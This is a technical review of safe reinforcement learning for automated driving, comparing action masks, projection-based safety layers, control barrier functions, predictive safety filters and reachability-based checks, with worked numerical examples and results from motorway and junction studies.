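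Stolz and colleagues trained each agent ten times with PPO on four tasks, none of which was driving. The first was to move a point to a goal without touching a round obstacle, the second and third were to balance a drone in two and three dimensions, and the fourth was to make a two-legged robot walk within a power limit. In the obstacle task, reaching the goal added 100 points and a collision subtracted 100. The average score was −71 without a mask, −20 with the ray mask, −14 with the distributional mask and 19 with the generator mask. The three masks did about equally well on the drones. For the two-dimensional drone, the software often could not find a usable rectangular safe set, so separate limits on each control would have failed there.

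In the walking task, the ray mask scored 1,942 and the generator mask 1,444, while ordinary PPO scored about 1. That comparison overstates the masks' advantage because the episode ended whenever the unmasked robot exceeded the power limit. Without this rule, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions stayed within the limit. The ray mask kept every action within the limit and scored about a tenth lower, a difference well within the variation between runs.

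To save computation, the 2024 version of the distributional mask updated the network as if the bell curve were uncut, so an update could push the policy in the wrong direction. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) corrects this with an exact formula for separate ranges and approximations for other convex shapes. In two obstacle tasks, agents struggled or failed to learn with the old updates and did much better with the corrected ones, although the old version did slightly better in one drone test.

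For a car with separate limits on speed and position, the corrected mask is a realistic alternative to rescaling. The formula adds little computation, and the network's outputs keep a fixed meaning. For example, a bell curve centred on 20 m/s still peaks there when the limit drops from 26.5 to 22 m/s.

### An obstacle with room on both sides

These masks fail mainly when a car can pass an obstacle on either side, for instance by steering 2 to 5 degrees left or right. A mask that stretched the network's output over the whole range from 5 degrees left to 5 degrees right would allow a crash. The software therefore keeps one of the two safe ranges and discards the other. De Cooman and colleagues keep the positions nearest to the car and call this restriction the main limitation of their method.

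Discarding one range leaves the other just as safe, but the policy can no longer choose which side of the obstacle to pass on. If the nearer gap leads to a queue and the other to an open lane, the car joins the queue no matter how well it has learned to drive. If the obstacle moves and the other gap becomes the nearer one, the same policy output can suddenly steer the car the other way.

The obstacle task of Stolz and colleagues avoids the problem because its agent can move in any direction. The software draws a line that touches the obstacle at the point nearest to the agent and forbids every move that would cross it. The agent can slide along this line until it has passed the obstacle, but a car cannot do this because it cannot move sideways.

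Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, studied the problem with a simulated agent that navigated between obstacles. He developed two methods that accept any number of separate ranges and compared them with penalties and several existing methods. When agents trained without obstacles and met them only in the test, the only effective method was to divide the actions into a finite list and mask the unsafe entries. When obstacles were present from the start, no method was best in every case. A finite list handles separate ranges easily, but it leaves gaps between its entries and makes the ride jerkier.

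The 2025 work of Stolz and colleagues includes a formula for separate ranges. The software first picks a range, with probability proportional to the share of the bell curve inside it, and then draws an action from that range. If the bell curve in the steering example is centred on 1 degree to the right and has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the car steers right 81% of the time and left 19%, and never in between.

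At ten decisions a second, however, drawing a new action each time would make the car switch sides about three times a second. A trained policy can avoid this by always taking the most probable safe action, here 2 degrees to the right, but the random switching would remain during training. Stolz and colleagues left tests of this method to future work. Their formula for entropy, the measure of randomness that SAC rewards, also needs a correction because it adds up the entropies of the separate ranges without weighting each by its probability.

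The agent can also choose the side as a discrete action and the speed as a continuous one. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) does this on the same simulated motorway. At every step, the network picks a change of speed, which the software rescales to the safe range with the piecewise linear map. For sideways movement, the network picks an "option", a ready-made manoeuvre that can last many steps: keep position, change to the left, change to the right, or make an emergency manoeuvre. The critic estimates a separate value for each option, so the policy can compare left with right instead of averaging them.

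A lane change takes about five seconds at full speed. Before it starts, the software applies the braking criterion at the car's target position and at the positions in between, assuming that all other vehicles stay where they are. This is a crude forecast, so the software repeats the check at every step and aborts the lane change if the check fails.

No agent crashed in ten training runs, whether it used hybrid options or only continuous actions. The hybrid agents earned the highest average reward during training and varied least between runs, but they took about 30% longer to train than the continuous ones. When De Cooman and Suykens tested the best policy of each kind in traffic from light to dense, the two performed about equally well. They differed mainly in comfort. The hybrid policy consistently took about five seconds to change lanes, while the continuous policy's lane changes varied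 widely and were often too abrupt.

Hybrid options solve only part of the problem of separate ranges. The software allows a lane change only if the target lies within the same single safe interval that the earlier method computes. This is often enough on a motorway, because a slow car ahead does not make the present lane unsafe as long as the agent's car keeps its distance. The safe positions can then stretch across all three lanes, and the policy can choose either side. But if another car cuts in so closely that the present position fails the braking criterion, both lane changes fail the check too. That leaves only the emergency option, which brakes and steers towards the nearest safe interval, even if there is more room on the other side.

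## Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one

Action projection changes only unsafe actions. The policy proposes an action from the full range, a safety filter checks it, and if it is unsafe, the car executes the closest safe action instead. The masks in the previous section mostly work by reshaping everything the network outputs, including actions that were already safe.

With a single control, projection is the same as clipping. With two or more, many changes would bring the action back inside the limit, and the software has to find the smallest. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed how to do this in three lines of code in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They called the result a safety layer because it sits on top of the policy network as an additional layer.

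### A linear model of a safety signal

A safety signal is a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. Distances, which must stay above a limit, fit the same scheme with the sign reversed. Let c be the signal now, c′ the signal at the next step and C the limit. Dalal and colleagues predict the next value as

c′ ≈ c + g(s)ᵀ a

where a is the list of control values and g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each control. The product gᵀa multiplies each control by its sensitivity and adds up the results. A small neural network computes g from the state, so braking can have a different effect on a bend than on a straight. Within any one state, though, the prediction is a straight-line function of the action.

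To train this network, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and minimised the squared difference between the predicted and the measured signal. A single hidden layer of ten units was enough. When the agent held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network's predictions were more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

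They also tried a general network that took the state and action together as input. It could represent curved relationships, but finding the correction required a numerical search at every step. The search worked but was slow, needed careful tuning, and could stop at a correction that was not the smallest.

### The smallest correction

If the actor proposes the action μ, the safety layer solves this problem:

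minimise ½ ‖a − μ‖² subject to c + gᵀa ≤ C

Because the constraint is linear, the answer is a formula:

λ = max( 0, (c + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg )

a* = μ − λg

The multiplier λ is zero when the proposed action is safe, and the action then stays as it is. Suppose the signal is 0.6, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivities are (0.4, 0.3) and the actor proposes (1.0, 0.5):

1. The proposed action would raise the signal by 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, to 1.15. That is 0.15 over the limit.
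2. The squared length of g is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so λ = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.
3. The corrected action is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.4, 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) = (0.76, 0.32).

The new action raises the signal by 0.40, exactly to the limit. The first control changes more than the second because it has more influence on the signal. When there are several signals, the software computes a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier.

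### No violations in four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer with DDPG on four tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fired the engines of a spaceship to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ended the episode.

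The comparison agents received a penalty for coming too close to the boundary, with six different widths tested for the penalty zone. Agents repeatedly violated the constraint at every width. The best width differed from task to task, with no visible pattern. In the spaceship tasks, agents with penalties did worse than agents without them, and neither learned a reasonable policy.

With the safety layer, Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training in any of the ten random seeds on any task. The violation counts they plot come from an evaluation episode after each training episode. The agents also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. These tasks suit the layer well because the spaceship earned a reward only at the target and a collision sent it back to the start, so an agent that kept hitting walls rarely received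 a reward to learn from.

### From a ball in a box to a car in traffic

None of the four tasks is driving, and the count of zero violations starts only after pretraining. Each of the 1,000 random pretraining episodes ran until a time limit or until the agent hit a boundary, which on a road would mean crashing. Dalal and colleagues reply that industrial operators set the limit well below the real danger point and have a cautious backup controller that takes over at that limit. Many operators also have logs from years of ordinary operation. Car makers have such logs too, but careful drivers seldom go near the limits, so their data lacks the variety that made the random episodes useful.

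Inertia is a bigger difficulty because the layer predicts only one step ahead. That is enough for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but for the spaceship, Dalal and colleagues had to start the corrections early, 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide.

A car needs a far larger margin. The earlier car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and decides every tenth of a second. If the safety signal is the distance to the wall, each 1 m/s² of braking changes the next reading by only half a centimetre. The formula contains no limits on the controls, so it would give 20 m/s² of braking to make up a shortfall of 10 centimetres. Without a margin, the first correction would come about 2 metres from the wall, but the car needs 25 metres to stop. A fixed margin of 25 metres would be too short at 30 m/s, where stopping takes 56 metres, and far too long in a car park.

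Using the car's stopping distance minus its distance to the wall as the signal, with a limit of zero, removes most of this problem. At 26 metres the signal is −1. Coasting for a tenth of a second would raise it to +1, and each 1 m/s² of braking lowers that result by about 0.25. The formula returns braking at about 4 m/s², the gentlest safe action. Looking one step ahead is enough here because the signal already accounts for the rest of the stop. Barrier functions and predictive filters supply constraints of this kind for harder cases. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the constraint for its projection layer from a barrier function.

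The formula also assumes that at most one limit is active at a time. This is reasonable in a box, where one wall is usually the closest, and even corners caused no trouble in the tests. In traffic, a car can be close to its limit behind one vehicle and beside another at once. If the worked example had a second signal at 0.95, with a limit of 1.0 and sensitivities of (0.3, −0.4), the proposed action would take that signal to 1.05. The second signal's multiplier is 0.2 and the first's is 0.6, so the software corrects only for the first, which has the larger multiplier. The resulting action, (0.76, 0.32), still takes the second signal to 1.05. A general solver would need more computation but would return (0.70, 0.40), which meets both limits. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging signals instead, for instance into the distance to the nearest wall, but they tried this only on their simplest task.

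Like the convex masks, a single linear limit leaves the car only one way round an obstacle.

### A retest that included driving

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the safety layer with other methods on six tasks. In one task, the agent controlled the steering and speed of a car in the MetaDrive simulator. A step counted as unsafe if the car hit something or was off the road. All the agents learned with TD3.

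| Method | Return | Unsafe steps in training | Unsafe steps after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 6.22% | 3.81% |
| Safety layer | 0.73 | 3.96% | 2.59% |
| One multiplier for all states | 0.74 | 2.33% | 1.85% |
| A multiplier that varies with the state | 0.69 | 1.30% | 0.66% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.73 | 1.30% | 0.85% |

With the safety layer, one step in 39 was still unsafe after training. Soft methods did better, although the safety layer is meant to enforce a hard constraint. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the layer's linear model and to its looking only one step ahead.

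The comparison put the layer at a disadvantage, however, because its signal was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Such a signal changes abruptly at the moment of the crash and gives a linear model little slope to learn from. Zhang and colleagues avoided hand-designed signals, such as the distance to the road edge, because those require knowledge of the particular task. According to the study's 2022 preprint, the linear model was also trained alongside the policy instead of beforehand. The result is therefore weak evidence about a layer with a well-chosen signal, but it shows how much the method depends on having one.

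Zhang and colleagues' own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, replaces the one-step signal with a second critic that estimates the total future cost of an action. Training penalizes the actor whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1. When the agent acts, the method also corrects the proposed action in up to 20 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the estimated cost, and stops once the estimate is below 0.1.

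In a task where a four-legged robot had to stay within a speed limit, an unconstrained agent broke the limit on 95% of steps. Correction alone reduced this to 39%, because small adjustments to a very unsafe action often did not make it safe. The training penalty alone reduced it to 5%, and using both stages reduced it to 0.6%. A decision took 2.5 milliseconds, which is slower than the safety layer's 0.8 but fast enough for a car. However, the critic learns what is dangerous from unsafe steps, so the method cannot guarantee safety while it is learning.

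*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines the two ideas. It approximates a learned safety critic as linear around the proposed action, then applies a closed-form correction. One version needs a model of the next state and uses the simulator's own equations. If training randomizes the simulator's physics, those equations no longer match it, and the correction can point in an inconsistent direction.

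### Near misses and gross errors

Even with a perfect constraint, projection can interfere with learning. In the worked example, these three proposals all lead to the same executed action:

| Proposed action | Predicted signal (limit 1.0) | Executed action | Squared size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.35) | 1.025 | (0.76, 0.32) | 0.0025 |
| (1.00, 0.50) | 1.15 | (0.76, 0.32) | 0.09 |
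| (1.40, 0.80) | 1.40 | (0.76, 0.32) | 0.64 |

The car moves identically in all three cases and earns the same reward, so the agent's experience doesn't distinguish a slightly unsafe action from a very unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. It affects all unsafe actions that lie on the same line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

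Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposed action and the learning algorithm stays unchanged. De Cooman and colleagues treat their rescaling function this way. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic learns the value of the executed action, and the program has to compute how the executed action changes with the proposed one.

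Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. In both cases, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the filter turns the proposal into a safe action, and the safe action leads to the next state and reward. Any behaviour possible under one view is therefore possible under the other.

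For some algorithms, even the learning process is identical under both views. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO, draws its actions at random from a bell curve, and its critic estimates the value of states, not actions. The states and rewards are the same under both views, so every update is also the same, given the same starting point. The proof does not formally extend to PPO or SAC, because they modify the basic update.

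### Where the gradient disappears

The two views differ for algorithms such as DDPG and TD3, whose actor follows the slope of the critic. Suppose the actor proposes 30 m/s, the limit is 26.5 m/s and the best speed is 20 m/s because traffic is slowing further ahead. The car drives at 26.5 m/s whether the actor proposes 30 or 29 m/s, so the critic has no slope there for the actor to follow. The actor's output doesn't change, and the car keeps driving as fast as the filter allows.

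If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal above 26.5 m/s, so its slope there is zero. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates the executed speed, and its slope correctly indicates that slower would be better. But backpropagation multiplies this slope by the filter's response to a small change in the proposal, which is zero.

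With two controls, only part of the information disappears. For the safety layer, the response is the matrix

J = I − g gᵀ / (gᵀg)

where I is the identity matrix. In the worked example its rows are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by (0.4, 0.3), the direction straight across the limit, gives (0, 0). Changes along the limit pass through in full. The actor can therefore learn to slide along the edge of the safe set but not to back away from it. At a corner where two limits meet, it may learn nothing at all.

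Markgraf and colleagues argue that this is worse when the filter is part of the policy, because the zero in the matrix is exact. A critic learned from samples is never perfectly flat, and its small errors can give the actor enough slope to leave the flat region.

### Penalties for triggering the filter

The usual remedy when the filter belongs to the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

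w ‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²

where w is a weight. With w = 1, the three proposals in the table above cost 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.64 points, so the agent can tell them apart again. Since the critic adds up future rewards, it also learns which actions will lead to corrections later.

When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty doesn't help in the same way, because its effect would have to pass back through the same matrix. Researchers instead add the squared distance to the quantity that the actor minimises. This pulls an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further inside, since the distance is zero once the proposal is safe. The added term also doesn't account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which predicts the total future penalty for a proposed action. The actor is trained using both critics, and the penalty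 critic's slope doesn't pass through the filter.

They tested all these versions on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a point between obstacles, and running a home's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns with TD3, where numbers closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result from four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance term | With penalty critic |
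|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Home energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, as expected from the theory, and some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it did as well or better. The results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points on the obstacle task, and choosing the best of four weights makes the remedies look better than they are. Training also took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the software had to differentiate a numerical solver at every update. A deployed car would avoid this slowdown because it only needs to compute the projection.

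A policy can come to rely heavily on its filter, as the number of corrections shows. On the drone task, the plain policy with the filter in the environment triggered about 194 corrections per episode. The heaviest reward penalty cut this to 46 and slightly improved the return. With the distance term, the return was decent but there were still 193 corrections, which fits the argument that this term moves proposed actions only as far as the edge of the safe set.

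Penalising corrections can also lower the score and lead to more corrections. On the obstacle task, A2C without a penalty scored −19.5 and triggered 57 corrections per episode. With the heaviest penalty, it scored −56.1 and triggered 100. The shortest route to the goal passes close to the obstacles, so performance conflicts with keeping a distance from the limit. Of the four tasks, this is the most like dense traffic, where a car that always stays well inside its limits may never merge. A designer who penalises corrections should therefore start with a small weight and check that the car still makes progress.

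Other experiments confirm that aliasing can stop learning. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) treated the filter as part of the environment, and 4 of 10 training runs stalled. The critic had become flat because the filter turned a range of proposed actions into the same action. Penalizing corrections removed the problem, but training the critic on the executed actions did not.

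### Exact gradients through a filter

Some simulators are differentiable, so software can calculate exactly how a small change in an action changes the reward. Learning from these analytic gradients often takes fewer simulated steps than learning from gradients estimated from samples. But every analytic gradient passes through the projection, so projection can remove more of the information the agent learns from than it would with sampled estimates.

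In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) tested projection, which moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, in training with analytic gradients. Their pendulum task has only one control, so no gradient passes back through a corrected action. Two of ten pendulum runs got stuck with projection, compared with one of ten without a filter. On a drone task, the return was −157 without a filter and −333 with projection. Adding the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions to the actor's loss brought the results level with unfiltered training.

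Walter and colleagues also tried the ray mask of Stolz and colleagues. That mask maps each action to a different safe action, so some gradient always passes through it. On the drone task it scored −251, better than plain projection. A variant that left safe actions unchanged scored only −432, and Walter and colleagues conclude that a filter's smoothness matters more for learning than how rarely it intervenes. However, training on the pendulum task took about 5 times as long with projection as without a filter, and 7.5 to 10 times as long with the ray mask.

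They also ran PPO and SAC with the filter correcting the policy's actions afterward, which is the simplest arrangement to add to an existing driving agent. On the pendulum, projection raised PPO's return from −596 to −10 but lowered SAC's from −14 to −1,083. SAC's updates use the probability of the action the policy chose, but the filter may have executed a different one. On the drone task, both algorithms did much better with the filter. Adding a filter to an agent that already trains well can therefore help or ruin its training, depending on the algorithm and the task.

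*SAGE* (2026), which concerns robots that work beside people, softens the projection during training. The software moves an unsafe proposal a fraction κ/(1 + κ) of the distance to the limit and raises κ over time. In the worked example with κ = 4, the proposal moves 80% of the way, from (1.0, 0.5) to about (0.81, 0.36). This preserves a fifth of the gradient across the limit, which full projection would remove. The softened action is used only to guide the policy's learning, while rewards and next states still come from the action the robot executes.

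## Making sure that a safe action will still exist in the next moment

Action projection works only if a safe action exists, and the car 24 metres from a wall at 20 m/s has none. To keep the car out of such states, the filter must also check that each action leaves the car with a safe action at the next step.

### An argument by induction

Let the filter accept an action only if every state that could follow is free of collisions and offers at least one action that the filter would accept in turn. Krasowski and colleagues treat this condition as the basis of all provably safe reinforcement learning. The proof takes three steps:

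1. The car starts in a state with at least one acceptable action.
2. It carries out an acceptable action. Whichever state follows is free of collisions and again offers an acceptable action.
3. The car is back in the situation of step 1, so the argument repeats for the rest of the journey.

The proof fails if the car starts in the wrong place, for instance if someone switches the filter on at 24 metres. It also fails if the car enters a state that was missing from the filter's set of possible next states, perhaps because the road was icier than the model assumed.

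An action is acceptable only if it leaves an acceptable action for the next moment, which must leave another, and so on without end. A computer cannot search an endless future, and predicting a few seconds is not enough. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares methods in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one when necessary. One of them, Sandboxing, predicts future states but does not guarantee safety for unlimited time. Designers therefore need a finite test of whether a safe action will always exist. They use either a formula or a plan that ends safely, and in traffic they combine this with a prediction of everything that other road users might do.

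### Control barrier functions

The formula is called a control barrier function, h. It gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts an action if

ḣ ≥ −α h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a decay rate that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts inside the set therefore stays inside.

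Suppose a car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, so that h = gap − 1.8v. If the leader drives at v_L and the follower accelerates at a, then ḣ = v_L − v − 1.8a, and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ (v_L − v + αh) / 1.8

For a follower at 20 m/s, a leader at 18 m/s and a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the limit works out as follows.

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
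|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 10 | 1.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 4 | 0 |
| 37 m | 1 | −0.8 m/s² |
| 36 m | 0 | −1.1 m/s² |

At 40 metres, the follower may keep its speed but not increase it, even though the gap is still 4 metres above the minimum. The decay rate determines how early the filter intervenes. With a rate of 2 instead of 0.5, the follower could accelerate at 3.3 m/s² at the same gap but would have to brake harder later.

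If the controls enter the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in the action, and finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program. Standard solvers handle this quickly, even when several limits are active at once. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2019 filter by Cheng and colleagues that saves more time by training a small network to predict the correction. The filter applies the predicted correction first and calls the solver only if the result is still unsafe.

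The inequality does not account for the limit on the car's brakes. At the edge of the safe set, it requires braking at (v − v_L)/1.8, so a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can comply only if it is closing at 14.4 m/s or less. Braking at up to 8 m/s² is enough if the leader stays the same car and brakes no harder than that, because a follower at the edge then matches the leader's braking with a delay and never has to exceed it. But if the follower is doing 30 m/s and a lorry doing 10 m/s pulls out 54 metres ahead, h is zero and the required braking is 11.1 m/s². No available action satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

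The designer must decide in advance what the car does then, and the obvious choice is full braking. That works in this case, because the car would stop 4 metres behind the lorry even if the lorry made an emergency stop at 8 m/s². If a stationary vehicle appeared at the same distance, h would also be zero, but the car would need 56 metres to stop and would hit it.

The function in the example is therefore not a valid barrier function for this car at motorway speeds, because its "safe" set contains states from which a crash is inevitable. A valid function has to account for how hard the car can brake. The braking criterion of De Cooman and colleagues does this, since its speed bound never falls faster than the car can slow down behind the same leader. Finding such a function is much harder for a car that steers among several moving vehicles. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of constructing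 one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### A plan with a safe ending

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for a formula by planning. At each step, it looks for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{L−1} that solves this problem:

minimise the distance between a₀ and the policy's action

subject to s_{l+1} = g(s_l, a_l), all states s_l safe, and s_L in M

Here g is the model of the dynamics, and M is the terminal set, a control invariant set such as "standing still clear of the wall". The car executes only a₀, but the filter stores the rest of the plan.

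Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². The filter calculates that the car could accelerate for one step, then brake at 8 m/s² and stop about 12 metres short of the wall. It accepts the action and stores the braking sequence. A tenth of a second later, it tries to build a new plan around the policy's next proposal. If it cannot, the car carries out the next action of the stored plan, which is still valid as long as the model was right. The stored plan is the fallback manoeuvre, and its next action is the safe action needed to complete the induction.

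Whether a safe action will still exist depends mostly on the terminal set. A filter might look one second ahead and require only that the car touches nothing in that second. It would let the car drive towards a wall at 20 m/s until the wall is 16 metres away, and full braking from there still ends in an impact at 12 m/s. With standing still as the terminal set, the same filter would find no acceptable plan at 20 m/s anywhere, since the car cannot stop in a second. The designer then has to lengthen the horizon to at least 2.5 seconds or choose a terminal set that includes moving cars, for instance all states with a safe distance to the car ahead. The one-second planner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described in 2016 lacked such a terminal set.

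Stored plans also help when the software fails. In experiments with projection, Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could prevent the solver from finding a solution, and they had to fall back on earlier results or a separate controller. Other limits are harder to remove. At high speeds, planning that allows for disturbances often works only with linear models. When obstacles move, the terminal set changes over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to build such a set into this filter so that the induction still holds.

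Ordinary model predictive control, the planning method behind these filters, can be used without a terminal set, which is a safe set where every plan must end. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, by Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (presented at a 2023 conference, published online in December 2025), tested a planner of this kind on a simulated three-lane motorway. The planner has explicit collision constraints, but the solver may violate them at a penalty so that it always returns some plan.

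The planner also simplifies its problem around its previous plan, which keeps the new plan close to the old one. SRMPC uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to generate a different trajectory, such as passing on the other side, which the planner then refines. The policy learned from a cost based on the distance and closing speed to other vehicles, with a multiplier that varies with the state. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes, each up to 400 steps long, that ended in a collision or off the road.

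| Method | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| SRMPC | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The combination is clearly better than either part, and it suggests one way to choose a side, which masks and projection handle badly. But it offers no hard guarantee. It failed in one of every five episodes in light traffic, which shows how little explicit constraints achieve when the solver is allowed to break them. Fischer and colleagues did not measure the computing time, which increases because the software has to simulate the policy several steps ahead before each plan.

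### Everything that other drivers could do

Unlike a wall, other vehicles move, so the car's plan has to be safe whatever their drivers do within the assumed limits. The filter therefore computes the reachable set of each nearby vehicle, meaning all the states it could occupy at a future time, and requires the car's path to avoid every position in those sets.

These sets grow fast. The table shows where a car now driving at 20 m/s could be if it can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction but does not reverse.

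| Time from now | Distance along the road | With a speed limit of 30 m/s | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16–24 m | 16–24 m | up to 4 m |
| 2 s | 24–56 m | 24–54 m | up to 16 m |
| 3 s | 25–96 m | 25–84 m | up to 36 m |

After one second, the car could be in the next lane. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, are 1.7 metres apart, and one could close that gap in 0.65 seconds. If the agent had to allow for every movement another car could physically make, no overtaking manoeuvre would be safe.

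The usual remedy is to assume that the other drivers obey some traffic rules. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, compute three sets for each vehicle and keep only the positions that are possible under all three sets of assumptions:

- The vehicle's acceleration stays within a physical limit.
- The vehicle keeps to the lanes it may use, observes a speed limit, does not reverse and has limited engine power.
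- Certain vehicles, such as one following behind, keep a safe distance from the learning car. Without this assumption, the follower's reachable set would soon cover the car itself.

If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software loosens or drops the assumption in later predictions. It also predicts positions over whole time intervals, which rules out a collision between two checked instants. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles and intervals.

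To cover the time after the prediction ends, Wang and Althoff require the plan to finish in an "invariably safe set", from which the car can stay free of collisions for unlimited time. They approximate this set by safe distances to the vehicles in front and behind, reducing the available braking on bends to allow for the tyres' limited grip. One planning cycle then has four steps:

1. Predict the occupied areas for the next two seconds.
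2. Compute the invariably safe set at the end of those two seconds.
3. Compute everywhere the car itself could go, remove the occupied areas, and extract corridors that lead to the safe set.
4. Find the trajectory in a corridor that is closest to the policy's proposal, first along the road and then across it. If there is none, use the previous solution or an emergency manoeuvre.

In step 3, the software sorts the corridors by how close their ends are to the policy's target lateral position, so the policy still has some influence over which side of an obstacle the car passes on.

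### Lane changes on German motorways

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested this kind of check earlier, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). They used drone recordings of German motorways, removed one vehicle from each scene, and had the agent drive from that vehicle's starting point to its final position about 12 seconds later. The agent could change lanes to the left or right, or carry on. For each choice, the software generated possible trajectories, added full braking at the end, and compared them with the reachable sets of the surrounding traffic. It removed every choice without a safe trajectory. If no choice was left, a cruise control with a proven safe distance took over.

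Two types of network took part, a simple one and one with a memory for earlier observations.

| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, no check | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, no check | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Simple network, with check | 0% | 75.4% |
| Network with memory, with check | 0% | 87.5% |

The agents with the check caused no collisions in training either. They reached the goal less often, but this measure counts a car as failing if it arrives after the recording ends. Their average speeds were almost the same as the human drivers'. The check also made the agents always keep the safe distance to the car ahead, which the recorded drivers sometimes did not.

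When the check was removed after training, the agents trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenes, far more than agents that had never had it, because they had not experienced the dangerous situations that the check prevented. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff also added the check to agents trained without it. Those agents reached the goal in 87% of scenes and caused no collisions. A designer who trains the agent in simulation can therefore leave the check out until the car is on the road and lose little, but a car that learns on the road needs the check from the start.

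### Junctions in Aachen

The same group found city traffic harder two years later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, used recordings from three junctions in Aachen. The agent could choose from 64 discrete actions, made up of the 63 combinations of three lane choices, three directions at the junction and seven accelerations, plus the fallback. Each plan covered 0.4 seconds and ended in one of two fallback manoeuvres. The car either braked at 8 m/s² to a standstill, or accelerated at 8 m/s² until it had left the junction and then braked. The second manoeuvre is necessary because stopping in the middle of a junction is not safe.

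The software ran two checks. A lane check compared the plan with safe distances to vehicles in the same lane and the target lane. A junction check rejected any plan that put the car in a part of the junction another vehicle could have reached by then. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff also trained agents with only one check, to separate the effects of the two checks. The table gives the range of results on test data across the three junctions.

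| Checks in use | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–75% | 1.4–7.2% |
| Lane check only | 55–76% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Junction check only | 30–52% | 2.4–4.9% |
| Both | 25–30% | 0% |

Only the two checks together prevented all collisions caused by the agent, as expected, because each covers a different kind of crash. The lane check does not seem to reduce performance. At two of the three junctions, agents with this check alone reached the goal about ten percentage points more often than agents with no check, probably because they had fewer bad actions to explore.

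Most of the loss comes from the junction check. It ignores right of way, so it treats any approaching car as if it might drive straight in, and the agent waits. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff left out a fourth, more complex junction because the agent mostly stopped there. They expect adding traffic rules to the prediction would help.

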